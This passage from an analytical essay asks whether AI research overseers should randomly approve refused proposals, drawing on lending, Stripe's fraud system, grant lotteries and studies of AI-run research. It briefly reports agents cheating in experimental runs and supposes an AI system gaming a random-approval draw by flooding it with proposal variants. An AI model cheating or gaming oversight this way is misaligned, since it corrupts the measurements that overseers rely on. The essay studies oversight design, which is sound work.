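Monedo avoided the compliance problem by taking people out of the decision. For its 1,967 random loans, it skipped the scoring step and accepted whoever applied. The default rate was 66% on those loans and 39% on ordinary ones, with default defined as falling at least three months behind on payments.

The 66% default rate comes from random loans to a sample of all applicants, including many whom Monedo would have accepted anyway, so the rate among refused applicants must have been higher. Kozodoi and colleagues put the company's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%, which implies that between 73% and 84% of refused applicants would have defaulted.

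That estimate is rough because the data are not fully consistent. The files contain 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 refused ones, an acceptance rate of 69%. If that is right, the default rate across all applicants couldn't exceed 58%, even if every refused applicant defaulted. Either the files are missing many refusals or the random loans came from a different mix of applicants.

Monedo's scoring system clearly had some skill, but its records of accepted borrowers were a poor guide to how well a new scoring model would perform. One of the study's four measures was the AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. AUC estimates based on accepted borrowers alone were off by 0.123. The error was only 0.011 when the researchers used a Bayesian method to fill in refused applicants' outcomes.

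The gap was smaller on a measure closer to a lender's actual decision, the default rate among the safest 20% to 40% of applicants. Accepts-only testing was off by 3.6 percentage points and the Bayesian method by 1.3.

Given these results, a company might hope to do without random approval, and evidence from lending gives some support for that hope. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, studied a British lender that occasionally accepted almost everyone, at a loss, to get complete data. Models built only on the applicants it would normally have accepted predicted repayment just as well as models built on everyone. The lender's normal standard was loose, though. It would have accepted two thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those went bad, so its ordinary records already contained many bad borrowers to learn from.

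A laboratory whose overseers approve most proposals, including many that fail, may also find its ordinary records sufficient for predicting which proposals will succeed. But estimating how many refused proposals would have succeeded is a different task. The British lender also learned that its ordinary records were sufficient only by accepting nearly every applicant for a while.

The Bayesian method also did much worse in Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations. In one, accepts-only testing predicted a default rate of about 1% among the safest applicants, but the true rate was 21%. The Bayesian method cut the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9, which would still be disastrous for a lender. Its accuracy fell further when simulated staff overrode the scoring model for reasons missing from the data, though it was still more accurate than ignoring the refused applicants.

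Bücker cites 2026 work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, which found that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model on filled-in outcomes, accuracy can rise while recall collapses. Recall is the share of target cases that the model correctly identifies.

It probably makes sense to use both. One batch of random cases can show which statistical correction works, and that correction can then be used until the applicants or the decision-makers change. However, Monedo's 1,967 random loans led to about 530 more defaults than the same number of ordinary loans would have. A laboratory also couldn't copy Monedo's design unchanged, because skipping the assessment would mean skipping the hazard check.

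### Blocked payments at Stripe

Stripe handles online card payments for businesses, and its fraud system, Radar, gives each payment a risk score. In a 2018 talk, Manapat, then a manager at the company, described a model that had looked good when Stripe trained it. A year later, engineers trained a new version in the same way on fresh data, and it was much worse. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour somewhat, but the main cause was that the first model had blocked the most obvious fraud, so the new training data contained few examples of it.

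Stripe's first remedy was to let through 5% of the payments it would have blocked, chosen uniformly at random. Manapat used invented numbers to show how this measures recall, the share of all fraud that the system catches. In the example, Stripe receives a million payments and blocks those that score above 50.

| Score | Payments | Let through | Fraud seen | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
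| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment stands for 20, by the same weighting that applies to research proposals, so the 4,000 frauds among them represent 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds that the blocking rule missed brings the total to 90,000, so the rule's recall is 89%. Without the release, Stripe would know only about the missed frauds, and recall could be anything from zero to 91%.

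In the same data, four fifths of the released payments were fraudulent, so one in five of the payments the rule blocked was legitimate.

Releasing payments with the same probability regardless of score wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. A payment with a score near 50 might be legitimate, so releasing it costs less on average and its outcome is harder to predict. Stripe therefore switched to a release probability that falls as the score rises. In one of Manapat's examples, a payment scoring 55 has a 30% chance of release and one scoring 65 has a 20% chance. At a score of 100, the chance might be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

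Manapat suggests treating this as a budget. A risk team might deliberately allow $10,000 a month in fraud losses, and the engineers would spend most of it on payments near the threshold. Manapat doesn't say in the talk who pays for fraud that Stripe chooses to let through, but when a cardholder disputes a payment, the merchant normally bears the loss.

Stripe logs each payment's score, its release probability, what the system would have done and what it did. Engineers can use that log to test any number of new models or thresholds on past data. To find out what would happen if they blocked only payments above 62, they add up the weights of the fraudulent and legitimate payments on either side of 62. A laboratory could use its random runs in the same way. If a second panel or an AI reviewer judged the same proposals without seeing the results, the laboratory could estimate, without further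 runs, how well those reviewers would have chosen.

The falling curve at first made Stripe's estimate of recall unstable. Stripe tracked recall over a rolling 90-day window. A released payment that had a one-in-10,000 chance of release has a weight of 10,000, so the estimate changed sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the window. In the invented example, one fraudulent payment of that kind would add 10,000 to a total of 90,000. Even a company with an enormous number of cases has to avoid very small probabilities.

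Repeated payment attempts caused a different problem, because what happens to one attempt affects the next. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. Manapat recommends treating the whole checkout session as one case and allowing or blocking every attempt in it. Research proposals also need to be randomized as a group when one depends on another's result, but separate variants of one idea are better randomized individually.

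Stripe used the method for several years. Manapat had already described it in 2015, and *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, by another Stripe engineer, Senthil Nathan, lists it among three major problems the company had solved in building its fraud system. Stripe's later account of Radar, *How we built it*, doesn't mention random release, so it isn't clear whether the company still uses it.

The figures in that account are a reason to keep checking. About one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments that Radar blocks, so even if it caught every fraud, roughly half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. Overseers who look for something rare can likewise have a very low error rate and still be wrong in about half of their refusals.

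### From loans and payments to research

Losses are easier to cap in finance than in research. A lender can lose little more than the amount it lends, and Stripe's engineers know the size of a payment before they release it. A laboratory can cap its compute in the same way, but a compute budget doesn't limit the damage from an experiment that goes wrong. A laboratory that uses Stripe's curve should therefore lower the chance of approval as the predicted chance of failure rises, but should never use the curve to set approval odds by danger. A one-in-10,000 chance of approval is reasonable for a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent, but it may be far too high for a proposal that could cause a disaster.

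*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes two further ways for lenders to limit losses. One is a floor, a score below which the lender never experiments. The other is to start with a very small loan. The paper concedes that a borrower may repay a small loan on time and still default on a large one, a weakness research pilots share. A floor also creates a barred group, so the lender gives up knowledge about that group in exchange for safety, as the South African lender did.

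Gains differ in the opposite direction. A lender can earn only interest and perhaps some repeat business from a good borrower, whereas one refused research idea might be worth more than all the approved ones. Lending trials may therefore understate the value of random approval in research. They can't show by how much, because a sample of four-month loans can't include anything comparable to a breakthrough.

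The biggest practical difference is probably the number of cases. Stripe's example has 5,000 released payments, so the 95% interval for recall is narrow, from about 88.8% to 89.0%. The equivalent figure for a laboratory is the share of all potentially successful proposals that its overseers approved. In the running example they approved 150 of an estimated 270, or 56%, but with only 60 random runs the interval is about 44% to 68%. A laboratory can tell that its overseers miss a good deal, but it would struggle to tell whether they had improved since last year.

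Stripe can also concentrate on borderline payments and still release enough of the others, which a laboratory with 60 runs can't do.

Outcomes are clearer too. A borrower repays or doesn't, and a cardholder disputes a charge or doesn't. Nobody has to grade the result, and the person who made the original decision can't easily influence it. Because disputes arrive late, Stripe's engineers waited about 60 days before training on new payments. A laboratory should likewise wait for its slower runs to finish before it computes a success rate, because counting only the finished runs may favour ideas that succeed or fail quickly.

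**Staff resistance** carries over most directly. Overseers who are judged by the success rate of the work they supervise have the same motive as the South African branch managers, and they can usually find a respectable reason to cancel a run. A laboratory can do several things about this:

- It can leave random runs out of any figure that it uses to judge overseers or research teams.
- It can have software start the selected runs, so that going ahead requires no second approval. AI agents make this easier than it was for a bank, where someone had to hand over the loan.
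- It can keep an emergency stop for overseers and publish how often they use it.
- It can compare the number of proposals selected with the number that the probabilities predict.

The last check takes a few minutes. In South Africa, 607 marginal applicants each had a 50% chance of approval, and the draw selected 280 of them, compared with an expected 304 or so. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. That isn't evidence of tampering, but it would be a good reason to look at the logs.

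## Field trials with grant applications and business plans

Research funders judge plans, as an AI system's overseers do, whereas lenders and payment companies judge people and transactions. Since 2013, a few funders have used a lottery for part of the decision. Nigeria's government did the same in a large business-plan competition, and an economist followed the entrants for five years.

### How partial lotteries work

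In a typical funding lottery, reviewers accept the best applications, reject the worst and draw lots among those in the middle. EMBO (2022), a European life-science organisation, calls this partial or focused randomisation.

The Swiss National Science Foundation keeps that subset small. Panel members vote separately on a nine-point scale, and a statistical model ranks the proposals from these votes, allowing for chance variation in the scores. The foundation funds proposals from the top down. If the money runs out within a group of equal quality, its research council may draw lots, an option introduced in 2021 (Swiss National Science Foundation, *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*). Reviewers agree least about proposals near the funding cutoff, according to *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021).

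Germany's Volkswagen Foundation made more use of random selection in Experiment!, a programme for unconventional research ideas. A jury chose its favourites, and the foundation drew further winners by lot from the other acceptable applications.

Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants at random among applications that academics judge to meet a quality threshold. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards of up to £10,000 from more than 1,200 applications.

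The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a similar method for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 over up to two years. It started them in 2013 because, it explained in the NZ Herald, highly innovative applications seemed too risky and kept missing its normal threshold. Under its *2024 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2023), a committee checks that each eligible proposal fits the scheme's intent, and the council then funds proposals drawn at random from those that do. The scheme is still running, and the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) lists seven new winners.

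| Funder | Funded without a draw | Enters the draw | Never funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss National Science Foundation | Proposals above the funding line | Proposals of equal quality on the line | Everything below |
| Volkswagen Foundation | The jury's favourites | Other acceptable applications | Unacceptable applications |
| British Academy | None | All that pass the quality threshold | All that fail it |
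| Health Research Council of New Zealand | None | All that fit the scheme | All that don't |

None of these funders pays for anything in the last column, so their lotteries can test reviewers' judgement only on applications the reviewers already considered acceptable. In Switzerland, the lottery can test it only on applications at the funding line, as in a tie-breaker design.

### Results from the lotteries so far

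The only published data on research output come from New Zealand. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, compared 88 short-listed researchers who had won or lost the draw, over an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

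A grant could therefore have cut a researcher's output by a third or raised it by nearly 40%. It would take roughly 1,300 similar researchers to narrow the interval for papers to about 10% either way. Counting papers is also an odd way to judge a scheme meant to find transformative ideas, because one breakthrough might add only a paper or two.

The British Academy's published results cover who applies and who wins. Its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that winners had become more diverse in ethnicity and institution. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported a significant shift in both applications and awards after four rounds. The change in winners may partly reflect the change in applicants, so it doesn't show how biased the old reviews were. Barnett is helping the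 academy analyse the trial. With more than 1,200 applications a round, it could provide a much larger sample than New Zealand's, although a £10,000 grant probably has a smaller effect.

Researchers who have no lottery to study often compare applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost. The Research on Research Institute, a consortium of funders and universities, found that this comparison can mislead when it includes only people who apply again. In its *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’*, people who lost at first had a higher citation impact when they reapplied than people who had won, probably because losers tend to reapply only if their research has gone well in the meantime. A laboratory could make the same mistake by following up only the refused ideas that somebody later revived.

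### Whether review scores predict results

The largest studies of reviewers' judgement use ordinary grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its panels give each application a percentile score, where lower is better, and the NIH mostly funds applications in order of score until the budget runs out.

Li and Agha (2015), reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, studied 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar careers and publication records, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The panels were best at telling the strongest applications apart. Grants with scores near 0 produced 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants with scores near 10, enough to double the average number of such papers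 per grant. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. The scores' AUC for identifying grants with above-average citations was 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Seventeen percent of the grants with a perfect score of zero produced no citations.

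The two results are compatible. In the second study, each additional point of score corresponded to 9.6 more citations, so an increase of one standard deviation (about 5.6 points) corresponded to about 54 more. That is a worthwhile gain when the average grant receives 291. But citations per grant have a standard deviation of 574, so the score accounts for only about (54/574)², or 0.9%, of the variance. A signal this weak helps a funder that awards thousands of grants, but it is almost useless for predicting whether one particular project will do well.

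Dropping the worst-scored grants also weakened the correlation, as removing one end of a range usually does. Fang and colleagues suspect that timing partly explains the remaining correlation, because papers collected more citations in later years, when only better scores won funding. Timing can't be the main explanation, since Li and Agha still found the correlation among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year.

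Neither study includes the applications that the NIH refused, which were 86% of the total in 2013. Li and Agha acknowledge that they can't test directly whether the NIH rejects high-potential work. They think it unlikely, because better scores go with better results among funded grants. That assumes the trend continues below the funding line, but about 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50 and were funded ahead of better-scored applications, and among these, worse scores went with *more* citations. Programme officers had presumably picked these grants for merits that the panels missed, so this pattern is weak evidence about the thousands of refused applications with similar scores.

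Data on funded grants could also understate reviewers' skill, because they exclude any hopeless ideas that panels correctly rejected.

### The YouWiN! competition

YouWiN! was a Nigerian competition for entrepreneurs aged 40 or younger, launched in 2011. The rules barred businesses dealing in weapons, alcohol, tobacco or gambling. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) evaluated the competition's first year, the only one with a randomized experiment.

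The competition attracted 23,844 applications, and markers chose 6,000 applicants for a four-day training course. Of these, 4,510 submitted a full business plan and 2,400 became semi-finalists. The organisers named 480 winners on merit, mostly by score. They then dropped 79 plans that scored below 30 out of 100, which left 1,841 for the draw. They drew 729 more winners, and the other 1,112 received no grant. Existing firms had a one-in-two chance of being drawn, and new firms had about a one-in-three chance. Winners received roughly $50,000 each, in four instalments tied to modest targets.

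The organisers followed the draw far more closely than the South African lender's staff had. They disqualified 13 of the 729 winners and gave grants to nine applicants from the losing group.

| Outcome | New firms, not drawn | Gain from winning the draw | Existing firms, not drawn | Gain from winning the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In business after three years | 54% | 37 points | 76% | 20 points |
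| Ten or more workers after three years | 11% | 23 points | 17% | 21 points |
| In business after five years | 53% | 24 points | 76% | 9.5 points |
| Ten or more workers after five years | 12% | 11 points | 15% | 13 points |

The gains shrank by the fifth year, when Nigeria was in its worst economic slump for three decades. Owners reported most of these figures, but interviewers also counted workers at many of the businesses. In the third year, they counted nearly three times as many workers at new firms that had won as at new firms that had lost. The effect on profits is less certain, because a few very profitable firms made the averages too noisy to show a clear gain in the third or fifth year. Each extra job in the randomly chosen firms cost about $9,600.

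So money made a large difference to plans that had not won on merit. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone used the same competition to examine whether anyone could have picked the best of them. The plans averaged 13,000 words, and twenty trained judges had spent 30 to 45 minutes on each, with names removed. McKenzie and Sansone analysed winners and non-winners separately, because a grant changes how a business does.

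Among non-winners, the judges' scores ranged from 2 to 73 out of 100 and did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. Among winners, those with higher scores had slightly more employees, but this link faded after adjustment for the larger grants that high scorers received.

Machine-learning algorithms with up to 566 facts about each applicant were only a little better than the judges at predicting which non-winners would be in business after three years. Guessing "yes" every time was right for 58.8% of the firms, and predictions from the judges' scores were no more accurate. Three machine-learning methods were right for 60% to 66%. A short puzzle test of the owner's abstract reasoning, used alone, was right for 67%.

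For investors, finding the few exceptional firms matters more. The judges' top picks included 13% to 16% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, and most of the models' picks included about 20%, compared with 10% for random picks. Each test sample had only 21 such firms, so the judges picked roughly three of them and most of the models picked four. The algorithms were not given the text of the plans, so a current language model might do better.

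McKenzie and Sansone caution that earlier rounds had already removed most applicants, and that failures may be easier to predict than successes. Some plans with very low scores remained in the data, and their owners did no worse than the others. But none of these owners had received a grant, so nobody knows what the plans that judges liked least would have achieved with $50,000.

### Objections to drawing lots

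Critics of lotteries worry about wasting money on weaker projects. Fang and colleagues reply that reviewers can't tell good applications apart, and suggest that the NIH identify the top 20% and draw lots among them. But by their own figures, a lottery would noticeably reduce citations. If the budget covers half of that group, funding the better-scored half gives an average percentile score of about 5 (lower is better), while a lottery gives about 10. At 9.6 citations a point, the lottery loses 48 citations a grant, or a sixth of the average. Based on Li and Agha's comparison within the same field and year, the loss is closer to 10%.

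The funder saves some reviewing in return. Swain (2022) describes in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method* how hard assessors find it to make time for reviewing. A funder could also avoid much of the loss by funding the very best applications outright, since scores are most informative for those applications.

The objection that lotteries are unfair is harder to settle with data, because people disagree about what fairness requires. An applicant with a strong proposal may resent losing to chance. The British Academy considers a draw less open to unconscious bias, and its chief executive told Times Higher Education that rejected applicants had become more accepting of the result. The organisers of the Nigerian competition hoped that a draw would reduce suspicion of political or ethnic favouritism. But they didn't announce the draw and kept that information for answering complaints,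 so the competition gives no evidence that applicants accept lotteries.

Reviewers may also feel that a lottery takes away their authority. Supporters of the Swiss scheme, writing for the University of Groningen, answer that they don't intend to replace peer review. According to CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), some panel members still feared that scores bunched near the top of the scale were pushing too many proposals into the draw. The evaluators found this fear largely unfounded. They also warned against using the scale to game the number of proposals that enter. In a laboratory that draws only among borderline cases, overseers who dislike the draw could shrink it by spreading out their scores. They couldn't do this if every eligible rejected proposal had a chance, whatever its score.

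### Lessons for overseers of AI proposals

The evidence suggests that overseers should be modest about ranking proposals that all look reasonable. If the NIH had funded only the better-scored half of the grants that Fang and colleagues studied, it would have funded 58% of the more-cited half, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. The overseers in the running example do much better, approving a third of the 900 eligible proposals and including 56% of those that would succeed, compared with about 33% by chance. Real overseers may not be that good, and a laboratory shouldn't assume that they are before it has run a draw.

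A laboratory can learn more from the draw if overseers score every proposal beforehand instead of only marking it "approve" or "refuse". The random runs then show whether scores predict results across all eligible ideas, including the least promising, which the NIH data can't show. But this will take many runs. With 12 successes in 60 runs, an AUC of 0.54 would have a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.72, which covers both useless and fairly good judgement.

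These trials differ most from random approval of AI proposals in what happens after a refusal. More than half of the new Nigerian entrepreneurs who lost the draw were in business three years later anyway, and researchers who lose a grant keep publishing. The trials therefore measure how much difference the money made. A refused AI proposal normally doesn't run, so running one at random directly reveals its outcome. The 37-point gain in Nigeria is therefore not an estimate of how many refused AI proposals would work.

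Much of what did predict success in Nigeria concerned the owners, such as their age and reasoning ability. Overseers have fewer such clues when all the proposals come from the same AI system, so they have to judge the idea itself, which the Nigerian judges did poorly. But an experiment with a defined measurement and a few days of compute may be easier to predict than a small business in a volatile economy.

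People also need time to write an application, which limits how many they submit. An AI system can produce hundreds of variants at very little cost. If each refused proposal has a fixed chance of running, a system trained to get its proposals run could succeed more often just by submitting more of them. A laboratory can limit this by fixing the number of random runs in advance and by not rewarding the system when the draw selects one of its proposals.

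## Studies that ran AI-proposed research

In a few recent studies, researchers or AI agents have carried out ideas that AI systems proposed. These studies show how well experts predict which AI ideas will work, and how reliably an idea can be judged once it has been tried. None of them drew its ideas from refused proposals, so none directly measures how many refusals are mistakes.

### Ideas assigned by chance

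Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, came closest to a random draw. They recruited 43 researchers, who carried out 24 ideas from an AI agent and 19 from human experts. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Each researcher named preferred topics and then received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method.

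Expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the resulting papers and code. Earlier reviewers had scored the same ideas as written proposals.

| Average overall score (1 to 10) | As an idea | After execution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Reviewers preferred the AI ideas on paper, but the order reversed once the ideas were carried out. The reversal may be due to chance, because the final scores of the two groups don't differ significantly when each idea counts once. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further is much stronger (p = 0.004), because comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes most of the variation between ideas. An overseer choosing from the written proposals would have favoured the AI ideas without getting better results.

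The earlier scores were hardly better at ranking the ideas within each group. The correlation between the overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. If the reviewers had refused the lower-scoring half, the refused ideas would have done about as well as the approved ones. But with only 24 AI ideas, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so the reviewers may still have had moderate skill at ranking them. Each final score is also an average of only four or five reviews, and noise in the scores pulls any correlation towards zero.

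The AI ideas averaged 3.4 on the reviewers' scale, where a 6 is just good enough for a major AI conference. Si and colleagues published eight randomly selected projects in full, and the best scored 5.3. A laboratory that sampled from a similar pool might find that its overseers ranked proposals poorly but were still right to refuse most of them.

The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards they looked at the results and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea had earned praise for a planned study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an automatic grader, and a reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of substitution for six AI ideas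 and no human ideas, but excluding those six doesn't change the result.

Overseers can avoid part of this mistake by writing down two numbers for each proposal, the chance that it works and its value if it does, instead of a single score for promise that combines the two.

Of the 66 researchers who started the study, 43 finished. One of the other 23 stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest gave personal reasons. If some of them really left because their project was going badly, the finished projects make the ideas look better than they were. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model more than two years old, so the size of the fall may not apply to current systems.

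### Agents that ran their own ideas

Wen and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and let it run the experiments as well. Their nine AARs worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. Methods were scored by the share of the performance gap they recovered, where 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The AARs reached 0.97 in five days.

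The AARs succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Strict overseers with the same expectations would have refused those directions. Wen and colleagues describe five of the AARs' methods, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93. One, which they call alien, scored 0.75 and selects training examples by how well the weak teacher's labels fit the strong model's own way of grouping the data.

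So refusing a direction because experts doubt it can mean losing a method that works, but the study doesn't show how often. Wen and colleagues picked the five successful methods afterwards because they were interesting, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. The AARs also shared their findings, so a doubtful direction may have succeeded with parts taken from a better one. A random draw would have made it possible to estimate the success rate, because it would have included directions that failed.

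Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine AARs without assigned starting directions. Its ideas soon converged on a few families, such as self-training, and its final score was lower than the first team's. If such a team's proposals were approved at random, the refused ones would include many near-duplicates, and the draw couldn't select directions the team never proposed.

Whether a method succeeded also depended on where Wen and colleagues tested it. Their best method worked on mathematics and coding problems too, while another worked on mathematics but not on coding. The method whose gain at production scale was indistinguishable from noise had scored 0.78 in the main test. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied it badly, so the production-scale result may not be a fair test of the idea.

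Chen and colleagues compared AAR ideas with human ones in August 2026. Their AARs, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten failures out of small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. For seven of the failures, the comparison included 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of work in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on an idea.

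The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. This comparison favours the AARs, since theirs was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas make better starting points. Thirty runs that each began from one human idea performed about as well as 30 in which the AARs chose their own direction. Giving five AARs five different human ideas didn't help either.

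In this setting, human guidance about direction had no measurable benefit, which weakens the case for letting overseers refuse directions on taste alone. Human knowledge may still have helped, because all the AARs had read a survey of human research before they started. They could also abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try.

The 30 ideas are also a small test of expert prediction, since the experts who proposed them presumably expected them to work. For three of the seven failures, no human idea improved every safety test without damaging the model's general abilities.

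In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject any method it found unoriginal, to push the AARs away from their usual ideas. The winning methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the tests that the AARs were trying to improve. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the more original method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing flattery. Two runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that there are good ideas that agents don't submit by default.

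Each trial here took half an hour on one chip. At that speed a laboratory can run nearly every proposal, so it hardly needs to choose at random. The AARs tried 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of those runs (2.4%) and excluded them. A laboratory that found cheating in a randomly chosen run shouldn't simply drop it, because proposals on which agents cheat may differ from the others. It could count the run as a failure under a rule fixed in advance, or repeat it with a fresh agent. At the same rate, 60 random runs would include one or two with cheating.

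### Why noisy refusals make a draw more valuable

In the TASTE study by Baig and colleagues, agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion and 49% across all 353 comparisons afterwards, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement after discussion was 68% on the 65 comparisons they felt strongly about.

These figures limit how accurate the researchers can have been. When two people disagree about which of two proposals is better, one of them is wrong. If they disagree 47% of the time, at least 23.5% of all judgements are wrong, and average accuracy can't exceed about 77%. It is probably lower. If each researcher picks the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

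a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this to 0.53 gives an accuracy of 62%, and setting it to 0.68 gives 80%. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief, they will often agree when both are wrong, and their accuracy could be much lower than either figure.

This kind of noise changes how many of the refused proposals a laboratory can expect to succeed. In the running example, 270 of the 900 eligible proposals would succeed, and the overseers approve 300. The table keeps these numbers fixed and varies the overseers' skill.

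| Overseers' skill | Successes among 300 approved | Successes among 600 rejects | Expected successes in 60 random runs | Successes lost per approved run displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 270 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| As in the running example | 150 | 120 | 12 | 0.3 |
| None | 90 | 180 | 18 | 0 |

As the overseers' judgement gets noisier, the rejects contain more good ideas, so running one in place of an approved proposal loses less value. If the overseers have no skill, a random reject is worth as much on average as an approved proposal, and the draw loses nothing. A laboratory can't tell from agreement alone which row describes its overseers, which is another reason to run the draw.

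Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they expected different results, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and running the proposal could settle the disagreement. In 21% of cases they weighed importance, practicality or novelty differently, which no experiment can settle. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. A laboratory can fix misreadings by having someone reread refused proposals, which uses far less compute than running them.

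The 53% figure probably understates how consistent overseers would be in practice. The researchers were comparing proposals from the 135 that remained after Baig and colleagues had filtered them in several rounds. Removing the weakest candidates makes the rest harder to rank, as it did with NIH grants. Agreement reached 83% when a researcher felt strongly after discussion and scored two proposals for the same research question at least two points apart on a five-point scale, although that rests on only 19 comparisons. Overseers may therefore be fairly consistent in their clear refusals but nearly arbitrary in their close calls.

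AI reviewers wouldn't remove the noise. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' confident preferences 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

### Harder research questions

AI ideas look much less promising when the aim is a new technique instead of a better score on an existing test. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, Owen and Bye asked agents to match a human technique from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The technique has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt came from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose method seems to have copied earlier work and slowed training down. It achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after allowing for the slower training, or 35% by a more generous assessment.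 Claude Fable 5's method achieved no gain.

Agents did little better on the unpublished papers that Kirgis and colleagues gave them. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a repost of a Nature Portfolio article, the original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments within days and reviewed the literature convincingly, but they settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when their method failed.

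Two studies from November 2026 suggest that AI is still weak at choosing what to investigate. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) adds that the agents still needed human guidance. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than those the researcher had published, but they mostly failed to pick better questions.

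Overseers who refuse most of the ambitious AI proposals are probably right more often than those who refuse modest ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that many tests of AI research ability cover only narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify. A laboratory should report the results of the random approval draw separately for ambitious and modest proposals, because a change in the mix could otherwise look like a change in the overseers' judgement.

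These low scores reflect execution as well as the ideas. Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to implement the paper's technique, got several negative results and gave up. If a laboratory had refused that proposal, then selected it at random and given it to this agent, the laboratory would have recorded a failure for an idea that works.

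### When the outcome label is wrong

The main objection to random approval is that an unbiased sample of proposals is of little use if the grades are biased. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* explains that biased grades are a particular danger in alignment research because many of its tasks lack clear criteria for success and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. These tasks include deciding what a test on a small model reveals about a much more capable one and deciding which research directions to pursue. The same mistaken beliefs may therefore affect both how overseers judge a proposal and how graders judge its results.

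The derivation of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator assumes that the laboratory observes yᵢ, whether proposal i would succeed, but the laboratory observes only gᵢ, whether the graders would call it a success. Averaged over all possible draws, the estimate therefore equals Σ gᵢ, the number of proposals the graders would call successes, not Σ yᵢ, the number that would succeed. Extra runs can't correct the graders' errors.

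Suppose the graders pass a share f of the real failures and miss a share m of the real successes. If the true success rate is s, the recorded rate is

r = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

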